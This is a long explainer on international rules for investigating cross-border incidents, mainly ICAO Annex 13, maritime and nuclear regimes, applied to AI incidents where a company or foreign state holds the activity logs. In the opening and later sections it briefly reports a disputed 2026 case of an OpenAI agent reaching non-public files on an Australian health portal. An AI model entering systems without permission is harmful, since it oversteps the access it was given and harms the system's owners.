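# Investigating AI incidents across borders when one state controls the evidence

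## What does it mean for a state to control the evidence of an incident?

The state that investigates an airliner crash can hold the wreckage and flight recorders for years without publishing a final report. When an AI agent enters a foreign government's computers, the record of what it did may be held by a company in another country, where the affected government has no power to collect it.

Four years after the 2022 crash of China Eastern flight 5735, China had still not issued a final report, according to MiGFlug's *ICAO Rewrites the Crash Investigation Rulebook*. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the Australian government's account of an OpenAI agent that reached non-public files on a health statistics website. In each case, one state wants an explanation and another has the evidence that would provide it. The state whose territory or jurisdiction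 contains the evidence is the host state.

Aviation has had international rules for investigating accidents when one state controls the evidence since 1951. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, set them out in Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international flying. States have agreed nothing comparable for AI, where even the basic terms need defining. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numerical values that a developer set by training it on large amounts of data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. An AI incident is an event in which the operation or use of an AI system harms people, property or computer systems, enters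 systems without permission, or comes close to doing either. The main evidence is usually the activity log, which records what the system received, produced and did, including its calls to outside systems.

### Four inquiries into one event

Suppose a disc in a jet engine bursts and the aircraft crashes. In the safety investigation, engineers ask why the disc burst and how to prevent it from happening again. In the criminal inquiry, police and prosecutors ask whether anyone committed an offence, perhaps by signing for an inspection that never took place. The families of the dead bring a civil suit against the airline or the engine maker for compensation. The aviation regulator opens an enforcement case to establish whether the airline complied with its licence, and can fine the airline or ground its fleet.

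All of them need the same disc, maintenance records and witnesses, often in the same week. Politicians may also open their own inquiry. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) lists Australia's response to the incident as a task force, a parliamentary inquiry and a possible referral to the federal police.

Only the safety investigation does not seek to assign blame. Under ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), its sole objective is to prevent accidents and incidents, and the state must keep it separate from any court case or administrative proceeding about fault or liability. *Understanding aircraft accident investigations*, a guide from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), gives the same purpose, and the EU has written the Annex 13 principles into law in Regulation 996/2010.

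The main reason is that a mechanic who expects a prosecutor to read his statement has good cause to say very little. Annex 13 therefore restricts the use of witness statements, cockpit voice recordings and the investigators' own opinions for any purpose other than the investigation. A note to the Annex explains that people may stop speaking openly to investigators if such material is disclosed elsewhere without a safety need. A safety investigation also has to answer questions that a trial can leave open. A court can convict the mechanic and close the case, but the safety investigator still has to find out why the checklist didn't catch the mistake and whether other airlines use the same checklist. An engineer at an AI company who had switched off a safeguard before an incident would face much the same choice as the mechanic, and investigators would lose just as much if he stayed silent.

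The separation is incomplete, however. A national authority may release protected records if it decides that the benefit outweighs the likely damage to this and later investigations. Investigators who suspect sabotage, hijacking or other unlawful interference must also tell the security authorities at once. ICAO acknowledged in March 2026 that recent accidents with suspected unlawful interference had raised doubts about whether safety investigators could work independently or finish their work. Some states had ended their investigations or transferred them entirely to other organisations, and the safety reports came late or never came. A foreign government's rights under Annex 13 apply to the safety investigation, so they have little effect if the host state closes that investigation and hands everything to prosecutors.

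### Why territory matters

International law treats making rules differently from enforcing them. A state may pass a law that covers conduct abroad, and its courts may try a foreigner for that conduct. But it may not send its officers across the border to search a building, seize a recorder or compel a witness to answer unless the other state consents or a treaty or custom allows it. Article 5 of the United Nations convention against cybercrime repeats this limit by giving no party a right to perform, on another state's territory, functions that the other state's law reserves for its own authorities.

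An outside investigator therefore needs the host state's permission to enter the country, visit the site, be present in the laboratory or get a copy of the data. States can promise that permission in advance, and under Annex 13 they have promised much of it. But if a host state breaks the promise, nobody may lawfully go in and take the evidence.

Aviation law builds on this principle. As ICAO explains in its public guidance, Article 26 of the Chicago Convention gives the inquiry into a serious accident to the state where it occurs (the state of occurrence). If that state has neither started an investigation nor delegated it, another state may ask to conduct one. Under a note to that provision, the request does not necessarily bring any right to reach the site, the wreckage or other evidence in the state of occurrence. The requesting state could therefore end up leading an investigation without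 access to that evidence.

Digital records complicate the rule because a government can sometimes obtain them without anyone crossing a border. It can order a company with a local office to produce data from a server abroad. Lawyers disagree about whether such an order breaks the ban on foreign enforcement. Jessica Shurson finds that states increasingly issue these orders and that they seem to conflict with the ban, and argues that the law should adapt by accepting a limited "investigative jurisdiction" that respects sovereignty. Kohl (2023), in *Fitbit health data, Apple's geodata and Google searches*, sees much less conflict, because the ban concerns displays of state authority on foreign soil and a request that officials make from their own territory rarely amounts to one. *Extraterritorial Enforcement Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* argues that the state where a server stands has a weak claim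 to shield the data from everyone else, because the server's location may be accidental and the state may not even know the data is there. It also calls for a strict test that weighs every state's connection to the data, since otherwise any government could take the data.

The main question is whether the ban depends on where the official acts or where the data is stored. Either way, the requesting state must still ask permission unless it has some hold over the company, such as staff, assets or customers within its borders.

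### Five powers over evidence

In practice, control of evidence consists of five powers, and a state can use each of them separately.

The power to notify comes first, because nobody can ask to see evidence of an event they have not heard about. Under Annex 13, when an accident happens, the state of occurrence must notify the states that have an official connection to the aircraft with a minimum of delay, and for all but the smallest aircraft it must also notify ICAO. It may not hold back the notice because details are missing. If the state of occurrence does not know about a serious incident, the state of registry or the state of the operator, as appropriate, must inform it.

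A state with the power to preserve evidence controls whether any will be left to study. In an aviation investigation, the state of occurrence must protect the aircraft and its contents from damage, theft, decay and unauthorised access, and must photograph or otherwise record any evidence that might disappear. For an AI system, the equivalent step may be as simple as suspending the automatic deletion of logs. A failure to preserve evidence is worse than a failure in any of the other four powers, because lost evidence cannot be recovered even if the state later decides to cooperate.

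States have different degrees of access to the evidence of an air accident. The lead investigator has unrestricted control over the wreckage and recorders. States with an official connection to the aircraft may each appoint an accredited representative to take part in the investigation another state runs. These representatives may examine the wreckage, attend the read-out of the recorders and receive copies of the relevant documents. A state whose only connection is that its citizens died or were seriously injured gets much less access. It may send an expert to the site, but that expert receives only the facts that the investigating state has approved for public release, progress updates and, eventually, the final report.

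Control of the evidence includes the power to analyse it, which a state may lack even when it holds the recorder. A damaged recorder may need a laboratory that few countries have, and Annex 13 recommends that a state without adequate facilities use another state's. The investigating authority also decides how far the analysis goes and which procedures to follow, so it can leave a line of inquiry unexplored without hiding anything.

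The last power is the power to publish, which the investigating state guards most closely. Accredited representatives may know the findings, but they may not reveal them or the progress of the investigation without that state's express consent. Other states may not circulate the draft report or documents from the investigation unless the investigating state has released them.

A state can share some of these powers and keep others. Suppose an airliner built in Belland crashes in Arvenia. Arvenia tells Belland within hours, posts soldiers around the wreckage and invites Belland's accredited representative into the laboratory, where engineers from both countries study the flight data together. But Arvenia never finishes a report, and it refuses Belland's request to release any of the findings. It has shared notification, access and analysis but kept control of publication. Belland's representative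 may still report home so that Belland's authorities can take safety action, and a fault in the aircraft may be quietly repaired. However, the families of those on board have no explanation, and airlines in other countries do not know what the repair was for.

Arvenia could also do the opposite and publish a long, confident report within the year without ever letting foreigners examine the recorders. Nobody outside Arvenia could then check the report's conclusion.

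### Delay, partial disclosure and suppression

When findings fail to appear, it is tempting to assume a cover-up. Three different things may be going on, and they leave different traces.

Delay means the state is still working towards publication but has missed the expected date. Under Annex 13, the final report should be public within twelve months if possible. If not, the state must publish an interim statement on each anniversary, describing progress and any safety issues. A delay tends to come with a reason that outsiders can test. Investigators of the 2025 Air India crash missed their one-year date because an examination of the engines in the United States was unfinished, according to CNA's *Air India crash report delayed due to unfinished engine examination* (2026). People in another country can confirm or deny an explanation like that because it refers to specific work in a specific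 place.

Partial disclosure means that the state publishes some of what it has and withholds the rest. Outsiders can often see the gap, as when a report describes the flight path in detail but says almost nothing about the crew. A gap is weak evidence of bad faith, though, because the rules require some gaps. States must keep the audio from cockpit voice recordings from the public, and investigators must not disclose the names of the people involved. ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that the state in charge may also keep its preliminary report confidential. Disagreement among the participants is a better sign. The investigating state must send its draft to the other states concerned and either include the substance of their comments in the text or, if those states wish, attach the comments to the final report. An attached objection shows the public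 where another government with access to the evidence interpreted it differently.

A state suppresses findings when it has them, or could readily reach them, and has decided that others will not learn them. Outsiders cannot observe that intention, so from abroad a suppressed report and a very late one look the same for a long time. Outsiders can record the surrounding facts, such as an anniversary that passes without a statement, an unexplained delay, a refusal to let other participants speak, or a safety investigation that ends early. None of these proves suppression alone, but several together, over some years, make ordinary delay hard to believe. The anniversary rule is probably most useful because it sets a date on which outsiders can record that the state said nothing.

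### The two meanings of "host state" for AI

In aviation, the harm and the evidence are usually in the same country, because the wreckage, the recorders and many of the witnesses are where the aircraft came down. People can therefore speak of the "host state" without specifying whether they mean the state where the harm occurred or the one where the evidence is.

With AI, the harm and much of the evidence can be thousands of kilometres apart. Suppose an agent that runs on an American company's model breaks into a hospital's computers in Portugal. Both countries could be called the host, Portugal because the harm happened there and the United States because the model and the company with the activity log are there. It is clearer to call Portugal the affected state and reserve "host state" for a state that holds the evidence in question. Portugal is then also a host state, but only for its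 own share of the evidence. The hospital's servers will have recorded which requests arrived and which files went out, but not what instructions the agent had, what it was trying to do or whether it has tried the same thing elsewhere.

Records can be stored in one state while another has authority over the people who control them. The company may keep its logs on rented servers in Ireland, perhaps only because they are cheaper there, while the people who can open, alter or delete those logs are under United States authority. For an investigator, authority over those people will usually matter more than the location of the servers.

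Annex 13 covers a mild form of this split. If an aircraft has a serious incident over one country and lands in another, the state of registry or the state of the operator must hand over the recorder data when the investigating state asks for it, and any state with relevant information must supply it on request. Those duties bind governments, which can normally order an airline to comply. In an AI incident, a private company initially holds all five powers over the activity log. The company finds out first, decides what to keep and who may see it, analyzes it, and chooses what to announce. Its home state has those powers only to the extent that its law gives it authority over the company. The affected state does not always publish its share of the evidence either. In late September 2026, neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had released the logs of the agent that entered the Medicare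 portal, as Martin reported, and outside researchers were working from archived copies of the website.

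## How does aviation law divide an investigation among states?

Annex 13 puts one state in charge of an investigation, normally the state of occurrence, and gives several others the right to take part, comment and object. ICAO published the current edition, the thirteenth, in July 2024, and it replaced all earlier editions that November. Its rules will apply until November 2028, when the amendment ICAO adopted in March 2026 takes effect.

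The rules are easier to follow with an example. A company in state A designed an aircraft, and a factory in state B assembled it. An airline in state C operates the aircraft, which is also registered there. It crashes in state D and kills passengers from several countries, including state E.

### Notification and custody of the wreckage

Under paragraph 4.1 of Annex 13, D must notify A, B and C. Paragraph 4.2 lists what the notice should contain, as far as D has the information. The list includes the aircraft's identity, the numbers of dead and injured, the nationalities of those on board, any dangerous goods, a contact for the lead investigator, and whether D plans to delegate any of the investigation. D has to report the nationality of E's citizens to the other states, but nothing in the chapter on notification obliges D to notify E.

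A, B and C must reply as soon as possible with any relevant information they have about the aircraft and its crew (paragraph 4.6). They must also tell D whether they will send an accredited representative.

D has custody of the wreckage. Under paragraph 3.4, A, B or C may ask D to leave everything undisturbed until that state's representative has inspected it. D must comply as far as is practicable, although it may still move the aircraft to free survivors, prevent a fire from destroying it or remove a danger to other traffic. When the wreckage is no longer needed for the investigation, D must release it to whomever C names (paragraph 3.5). D decides when that is, so it can keep the wreckage for a long time if the investigation is long.

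From 26 November 2026, the thirteenth edition also extends the Annex to remotely piloted aircraft that hold an airworthiness certificate or fly under an operator authorisation. For these aircraft, a note to paragraph 5.6 counts the pilot's ground station and the data link to the aircraft as relevant evidence. If the station is in a different country from the crash, D would have to rely on paragraph 5.14, which requires any state to supply the relevant information it has when the investigating state asks.

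### The duty to investigate and the option to delegate

D must open an investigation into the accident and is responsible for running it (paragraph 5.1). D has the same duty for a serious incident, which ICAO distinguishes from an accident only by its result, if the aircraft's maximum mass is over 2,250 kg. For serious incidents involving smaller aircraft, ICAO only recommends an investigation.

The investigating authority must be independent of the aviation regulator and of any other body that could interfere with its work (paragraph 3.2). It must also have unrestricted access to all available evidence without delay (paragraph 5.4.3). But the authority belongs to state D, and other governments may doubt its independence if they suspect that D's government was involved in the crash.

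D may delegate all or part of the investigation to another state or to a regional investigation organisation, if both sides agree. ICAO's guidance suggests this where D lacks the resources or another state is better placed to investigate. If D delegates the whole investigation, the other state also issues the final report, but if D delegates only a part, such as reading out the recorders, D usually remains responsible for the report.

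Even if D delegates the whole investigation, it must still use every means to help. If significant new evidence appears after the investigation has closed, the state that conducted it must reopen it, but first needs the consent of the state that instituted it, which here is D (paragraph 5.13).

If D does nothing, C may ask it in writing to delegate the investigation, followed in order by A and B (paragraph 5.1.3). If D does not answer within thirty days, the state that asked should go ahead with whatever information it has. If D refuses within the thirty days, the paragraph provides no further step.

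### What accredited representatives may do

In 1944 only C would have had a place in the investigation. The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), known as the Chicago Convention, provides for observers only from the state of registry. An ICAO amendment of 1965 added rights for the state of manufacture, and an amendment of 1975 added rights for states whose citizens had died. Today A, B and C may each appoint an accredited representative (paragraph 5.18). C is both the state of registry and the state of the operator but has only one representative, because the Annex treats the operator's state separately only when an airline flies a leased, chartered or interchanged aircraft registered in another state (paragraph 2.2).

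Paragraph 5.25 opens all aspects of the investigation to these representatives. Besides examining the wreckage and attending the read-out of the recorders, they may:

- obtain witness information and suggest lines of questioning;
- have full access to all relevant evidence as soon as possible;
- take part in component examinations, tests and simulations away from the crash site;
- join the meetings at which investigators discuss the analysis, the causes and the safety recommendations; and
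- make submissions on any element of the investigation.

They do all this under the control of D's lead investigator, and a note adds that D's procedures determine the form of their participation. No paragraph gives them a vote on the findings, so D can adopt a conclusion that A's representative disagrees with.

Representatives bring advisers, many of whom come from the companies whose work is under examination. C's representative must have at least one adviser proposed by the airline (paragraph 5.19), and A and B may appoint advisers proposed by the designer and the manufacturer (paragraph 5.20). Guidance from the United Kingdom's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2025) lists the regulator, the operator and the manufacturer among the possible sources of British advisers. The branch sends representatives or experts to about 50 to 100 overseas investigations a year.

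Admitting the companies makes sense because nobody else knows the aircraft as well, but it means that the outsiders with the best access are not neutral. A's delegation includes engineers whose employer would prefer that the cause lay elsewhere, and C's includes airline staff.

Any state that provides information, facilities or experts at the investigating state's request may appoint an accredited representative (Annex 13, paragraph 5.23), although the investigating state may limit that person to the matter on which their state helped. A country that analyses the flight recorders in its laboratory, for example, can join the investigation even if it has no other connection to the accident.

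### The duty not to disclose

In return for access, representatives and their advisers must give D all the relevant information they have, and they may not reveal findings without D's express consent (paragraph 5.26). Paragraph 6.2 extends the ban to the draft report and other documents that D has not released. Any state that has data from the aircraft's flight recorders must also pass it to D without delay and keep it confidential (paragraph 5.14.2). For example, if D sends a damaged recorder to a laboratory in A, A may have a full copy of the data but no right to publish any of it.

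These rules protect the investigation from leaks and from companies that want to get their version out first. They also normally require D's consent for any disclosure. A government that takes part in the investigation learns far more about the crash than one that stays out, but it gives up most of its freedom to speak publicly about it.

As an exception, a participating state may issue its own safety recommendations without the investigating state's consent, after "coordinating" with it (paragraph 6.8.1). Coordination presumably means less than permission, since ICAO requires express consent elsewhere in the Annex but not here. A could therefore recommend that airlines inspect a particular valve, even if D wanted it to wait. But the duty under paragraph 5.26 still applies, so A would have to word the recommendation without revealing D's findings.

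### States whose citizens died

E may appoint an expert under paragraph 5.27, but according to the AAIB, the expert has no right to take part in the investigation, receive the draft report or comment on it, because such experts would not normally have information that helps the investigation. They mainly pass information to the families and explain technical findings once D releases them.

That makes sense if the only question is who can help find the cause, but it is less convincing as a way to decide who needs to know. If two hundred of E's citizens died and none of A's, A's representative would still read the draft report, while E would have to wait for the published version.

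D can give E more than the minimum. It may ask E for help, which would entitle E to an accredited representative, or it may consult E's expert on the draft. ICAO also recommends that D release established facts in a timely manner for at least the first year (paragraph 5.28), but E cannot insist on any of these steps.

### Protected recordings

Paragraph 5.12 protects some evidence even from D's own courts and public. It covers cockpit voice and image recordings, witness statements, medical and private information, air traffic control recordings, communications between the people who operated the aircraft, the investigators' analysis and opinions, and the draft report. D may release these for purposes other than the investigation only after an authority has weighed the benefit of release against the harm, a step ICAO calls the balancing test.

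For court cases and disciplinary proceedings, Appendix 2 of the Annex also requires the authority to be satisfied first that an important disputed fact cannot be settled without the record. The authority then considers, among other factors, why the record exists, how the requester wants to use it, whether the names could be removed, and whether the record reasonably suggests gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal intent. D chooses the authority, which may be a court. A, B and C have no vote in the decision, although it may make their own pilots or engineers less willing to talk.

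The final report may use protected material only where it is relevant to the analysis. Even then, the cockpit audio recording is not made public, so readers usually get selected words or a description of what the crew said.

The list in paragraph 5.12 includes the investigators' analysis of data from the flight data recorder, but not the raw data, such as speed, altitude and the position of the controls. D may choose to give the raw data the same protection, and ICAO recommends that states consider whether other records need that protection. But the Annex doesn't require D to keep the raw data from the public, and a state that withholds it cannot cite the rule on cockpit voice recordings as its reason.

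Prosecutors and safety investigators may both want custody of a recorder. A note to paragraph 5.10 suggests having a court official carry the recorder to the laboratory, so that it stays in the official's custody.

### From the draft to the final report

D must send a short preliminary report to A, B, C and ICAO, normally within thirty days (paragraphs 7.1 and 7.4). The public has no right to this report, but ICAO recommends that D publish a preliminary report within the same period for accidents that attract heightened attention (paragraph 5.4.6).

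D must send its draft final report to A, B, C and any other state that took part, and invite their comments (paragraph 6.3). They have thirty days to comment, which D must extend to sixty if a state gives notice that it needs the time. IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the airlines' trade association, describes the period the same way. The states concerned can agree on a longer one. Earlier editions of the Annex gave states sixty days from the start.

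D must either work each comment into the text or append it, so it cannot lawfully drop an objection that arrived in time. However, a note limits appended comments to specific technical points on which the states could not agree. For example, A could attach its view that the data show a mechanical failure before the aircraft turned. It would probably have more trouble attaching a complaint that D had kept A's engineers out of the laboratory, since that is a dispute about procedure.

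A's right to object also depends on D producing a draft. If D never circulates one, the comment period never begins and A has no report to attach its objections to.

The twelve-month target for the final report (paragraph 6.5) applies only "if possible", which gives D considerable leeway because large investigations often need longer. D must publish an interim statement on each anniversary until the report is out (paragraph 6.6), without that qualification. But the Annex sets no minimum length for the statement and no limit on how many years D may keep issuing them. D could comply for a decade by publishing one page a year, provided each page described the investigation's progress and any safety issues.

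If D publishes neither document within a reasonable time, a participating state may ask D for consent to release its own statement on the safety issues (paragraph 6.6.1). It may release the statement if D consents or does not reply within thirty days, but not if D refuses. The same rule applies to a request to take over the investigation.

### How binding are the rules?

The strongest obligations are in Article 26 of the Chicago Convention itself (formally the *Convention on International Civil Aviation*), and they are narrow. The article applies only when an aircraft of one contracting state has an accident in the territory of another, and the accident kills or seriously injures someone or indicates a serious technical defect. The Convention does not apply to military, customs or police aircraft. Where Article 26 applies, D must hold an inquiry, let C appoint observers, and send C the report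 and findings. D must follow ICAO's procedure only "so far as its laws permit". The article does not mention A, B, E or the public.

The remaining rights and duties come from Annex 13, which contains standards and recommended practices. Standards use "shall" and cover matters on which ICAO considers uniform practice necessary for safety or regularity, while recommended practices use "should" and cover matters on which it considers uniform practice desirable. The rules on notification, access for accredited representatives, confidentiality, consultation on the draft and publication are all standards. The law firm DAC Beachcroft stresses that this includes the rules on the final report and interim statements. A state that fails to issue an interim statement on an anniversary of the accident has therefore departed from a standard.

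The rules that would help most against an uncooperative state are recommended practices, which are weaker than standards. They cover requests to take over a neglected investigation, requests to release a separate safety statement, and the early public report.

States can also opt out of standards. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) explains that ICAO's standards bind its member states, which must comply with them or notify their disapproval or differences. Under Article 38 of the Convention, a state must notify ICAO immediately if it finds a standard impracticable to follow or considers a different rule necessary. ICAO only invites this notice for recommended practices.

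ICAO's governing Council limited these opt-outs in a 1951 resolution that the Annex still reprints. States may deviate from any provision of Annex 13, but they must still meet the three duties in Article 26 for the accidents it covers. D therefore could not use a notice of difference to exclude C's observers or deny C the report. Under the resolution, D could use one to end A's right to examine the wreckage, B's right to comment on the draft, or its own duty to publish.

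A notice of difference at least warns other governments in advance. A state that withholds its report without having filed a notice has broken the rule, which raises the question of what anyone can do about it.

### Who can enforce them?

Another state can bring a case, but it will take time and may achieve little. Under the Convention articles reproduced in ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, any state concerned in a dispute over the Convention or its Annexes can apply to the ICAO Council if negotiation fails. The Council has 36 member states, and a member that is party to the dispute may not vote on it. Families, airlines and manufacturers cannot apply, so they need a government willing to take up their complaint.

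The losing side may appeal to an arbitral tribunal or to the International Court of Justice, which has replaced the Permanent Court of International Justice. In a dispute about an investigation, an appeal suspends the Council's decision until the tribunal or court rules. D could therefore withhold its findings throughout the negotiation, the Council's proceedings and the appeal.

The penalties are poorly suited to late accident reports, which are the fault of governments, not airlines. If an airline does not comply with a final decision, other states must close their airspace to it, which could be ruinous. A government in default under the dispute procedure loses its vote in ICAO's Assembly and Council, but nothing in these articles allows ICAO to fine the state, collect the wreckage or publish the report itself.

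EU members must also comply with Regulation 996/2010. Elsewhere, whether a state complies depends largely on its own law, its concern for its reputation and its wish for similar treatment when its own aircraft crash abroad.

### The four states compared

The table sets out the main rights and duties of the four states after the crash in D.

| State | Role | Main rights | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
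| A | Design | Appoint an accredited representative (5.18) and company advisers (5.20); comment on the draft (6.3) | Send D information about the aircraft (4.6); keep findings confidential (5.26) |
| B | Manufacture | The same as A | The same as A |
| C | Registry and operator | The same access and right to comment; observers and a copy of the report under Article 26; first right to ask for delegation (5.1.3); return of the wreckage (3.5) | Send D information about the aircraft and crew (4.6); appoint an adviser proposed by the airline (5.19); keep findings confidential (5.26) |
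| D | Occurrence | Control the investigation (5.4) and the evidence (5.6); decide what others may disclose (5.26, 6.2) | Notify (4.1); protect the evidence (3.3); investigate (5.1); consult on the draft (6.3); publish a final report or interim statements (6.5, 6.6) |

D has the most power, but three other governments with different interests can watch how it uses that power. A and B want to know whether the aircraft is sound. C licensed the airline and has its pilots' training and medical records. If D blamed the crew without good evidence, C would have a motive to object and the documents to support its case.

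### When the crash happens at home

If the same aircraft crashes on a domestic flight inside C, then C is the state of occurrence as well as the state of registry and of the operator, and D has no part in the case.

Article 26 no longer applies, because the aircraft is not foreign. Annex 13 still applies, because it covers accidents wherever they occur (paragraph 2.1). C must still investigate, and must notify A, B and, for an aircraft of this size, ICAO (paragraph 4.8). But all of A's and B's rights now depend on standards from which C may notify a difference.

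| Check on the investigating state | Crash in D | Crash in C |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to hold an inquiry | Article 26 and Annex 13 | Annex 13 only |
| States that may appoint accredited representatives as of right | A, B and C | A and B |
| Rights that no notice of difference can remove | C's observers and C's copy of the report | None |
| Outside government with its own records on the airline and crew | C | None |
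| States that may have comments appended | A, B and C | A and B |
| States that may ask to take over a neglected investigation | C, then A, then B | A, then B |

The loss is greatest on questions about the airline. A's representative may still ask about the pilots' training, health or working hours, because participation covers all aspects of the investigation. But only C holds the files with the answers, and A has no records of its own to check them against. C's authority would also be judging an airline that another part of C's government licensed and supervised, so the authority's legal independence from the regulator matters far more than it did when D was investigating another state's airline.

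A and B can still strongly challenge C on technical matters. If C blamed a design fault, A's engineers could test the claim and attach an objection. But they also have a commercial reason to object, so a reader who sees C blame the aircraft and A blame the crew may not know whom to believe. Every government with full access here has a stake in the aircraft or the airline, whereas D, in the first case, did not necessarily have one.

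The number of foreign states involved can fall further, because one country often both designs and assembles an airliner. After a domestic crash, that country would be the only foreign state with the right to see the evidence. If few foreigners were on board, there may be no state in E's position.

A lease can restore one of the checks. Under Article 17 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, an aircraft has the nationality of the state that registers it. If C's airline had leased the aircraft and left it on state F's register, the same domestic crash would involve a foreign aircraft. Article 26 would then require C to admit F's observers and send F the report. How much F could contribute would depend on the lease, because responsibility for airworthiness may lie with the state of registry, lie with the state of the operator or be split between them, as ICAO notes.

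## How do shipping, nuclear, disease and chemical weapons rules divide it?

As in aviation, one state may know far more than the states affected about a shipping accident, a nuclear accident, a disease outbreak or suspected chemical weapons. Governments have agreed rules for all four, but the rules differ on who must report an event, who leads the inquiry, who may enter without the host state's consent, and what follows if the host state refuses.

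### Shipping

The state that registers a ship is its flag state, and the state in whose waters an accident happens is the coastal state. Both have a claim to investigate and have to agree on which will lead, whereas in aviation the state of occurrence normally investigates. The rules are in the Casualty Investigation Code of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. IMO adopted the Code in 2008, and it has been mandatory since January 2010 under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea.

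If a shipping accident happens in a coastal state's territorial sea, the flag state and the coastal state must notify each other and then the other "substantially interested states". Further out, the flag state notifies them. A state is substantially interested if its citizens died or were seriously injured, if the accident badly damaged its environment, or if it has information that the investigators consider useful. The flag and coastal states always qualify. Compared with Annex 13, these rules give victims' governments more say, because they can ask for the draft report and comment on it, but give the state where the ship was built less, because it has no automatic place in the investigation.

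The Code requires a safety investigation only for a "very serious" casualty, one in which the ship is lost, someone dies or the environment is severely damaged. The flag state must ensure that the investigation takes place. For an accident in territorial waters, the flag state and the coastal state must consult and try to agree on who will lead, and they may give the job to a third state. The Code has no rule for settling a disagreement, and each state may run its own investigation unless and until they agree. A flag state that takes full part in another state's investigation has met its own duty.

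Neither state can block the other's inquiry, so much depends on who can reach the ship. A coastal state can board and detain a ship in its harbour. On the high seas, other states generally need the flag state's permission to board. The Code requires every state to pass laws that let safety investigators board ships, interview crews and collect evidence, but it does not authorise foreign officers to use these powers on their own initiative.

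The arrangement worked well in the Dali case. On 26 March 2024 the Dali, a container ship registered in Singapore, lost power twice while leaving Baltimore and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six construction workers. Singapore was the flag state, but the ship, its crew and the wreckage of the bridge were all in the United States.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) led the safety investigation. According to its report, *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), it heard of the accident 47 minutes after impact. That evening its investigators boarded the ship, began interviewing the crew and retrieved the data from the voyage data recorder, the ship's equivalent of a flight recorder. Singapore did not contest the lead. Its Ministry of Transport told parliament, in a *Written Reply to Parliamentary Questions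 on Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's Probe* (2024), that Singapore's safety investigators were taking part in the American inquiry while the country's port authority ran a separate one. The port authority was also one of eight parties to the NTSB investigation, alongside the ship's operator and its builder.

The NTSB published its final report in November 2025, about twenty months after the accident. It traced the first loss of power to a badly fitted label that had kept a wire from connecting securely. If the ship had lost power a few days later and hit another vessel in mid-ocean, the United States could not have boarded the Dali in its own harbour and would have depended on Singapore's cooperation.

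The investigators had access to the ship, but its recorder had stopped storing data from the ship's systems three seconds after the first blackout. The NTSB also wants new standards for the software that plays back recordings, including better ways to export data from manufacturers' proprietary formats.

Criminal charges followed the safety investigation. In May 2026 the US Department of Justice's *Foreign Operators and Technical Superintendent of M/V Dali Indicted* announced charges against two companies, one in Singapore and one in India, and a manager who worked for both. The charges include obstructing the NTSB, partly because the manager allegedly lied to it about a fuel pump. AP (2026) reported that in June prosecutors charged the ship's chief engineer with failing to report the same pump to the Coast Guard. The trial of the operator and the manager is due in October 2027, and the allegations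 remain unproven. Although lying to investigators differs from admitting a mistake to them, engineers interviewed in future investigations may be unsure whether they can admit a mistake without being prosecuted.

The Code works less well when the flag state does little and no other state has the ship. Fourteen states and seven industry bodies pointed out to IMO in *Proposal for a review of the Casualty Investigation Code* (2024) that 39 bulk carriers were lost between 2010 and 2019, but only 24 investigation reports were available by January 2020. They also repeated an industry complaint that the Code has no effective time limit for a report.

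A later count was only slightly better. The *Bulk Carrier Casualty Report 2025* (2025) from INTERCARGO, an association of bulk carrier owners, lists 20 losses. Reports were available for 13 of them in February 2025, although its text gives the number as 14. Those reports took 25.5 months on average, and the slowest took 44. Panama had lost seven ships and reported on four, while China had lost two and reported on neither. For the losses without reports, the figures do not show whether the flag state withheld its findings, never investigated properly, or was still investigating.

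A published report may still not be useful. IMO's reviewers assessed 59 reports and found that 34 met its quality criteria, according to the *III 12 Summary Report* (2026) by Bureau Veritas, a ship inspection and certification company. IMO began its first full review of the Code in July 2026 and aims to finish in 2028. Timeliness is one of the review's main subjects, but some governments want to keep their deadlines flexible.

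The Code provides no penalty if a flag state refuses to cooperate. The IMO audits whether its members comply with its treaties. Other interested states may investigate with whatever evidence they have.

### Nuclear accidents

When reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not tell its neighbours. Two days later, workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant found radioactive contamination that had not come from their own reactors. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening.

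Governments adopted the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* five months after the Chernobyl explosion. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could affect another state's safety. The state responsible must immediately notify the states that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then supply what it knows about the release, the weather, its radiation measurements and the protective steps it has taken.

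The duty does not cover nuclear weapons accidents, though states may report them voluntarily. The Convention also does not cover a reactor accident that contaminates only the host state's territory and has no prospect of spreading.

These limits follow from the aim stated in the preamble to the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, which is to get information to other states early enough to minimise the radiological consequences across borders. A neighbouring state can decide whether to keep children indoors or destroy milk without knowing why the reactor failed. The host state must report the known or suspected cause only where it is relevant to the release. An affected state may ask for more information, which the host must provide promptly "as far as is reasonably practicable".

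The host state leads the investigation under its own law and decides whether to invite anyone. The Convention gives no other state, nor the IAEA, a right to investigate. IAEA inspectors do have rights of entry under separate agreements, but those agreements exist to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

As a result, although foreign instruments revealed the Chernobyl accident within two days, the IAEA's safety advisory group took six years to correct its explanation of the cause. In August 1986 Soviet experts gave the IAEA a detailed account that put most of the blame on the operators, and the group based its first report on that account. In 1992, with new information from Soviet experts, the group gave much more weight to the reactor's design, including control rods that could briefly increase the power when operators inserted them to shut the reactor down.

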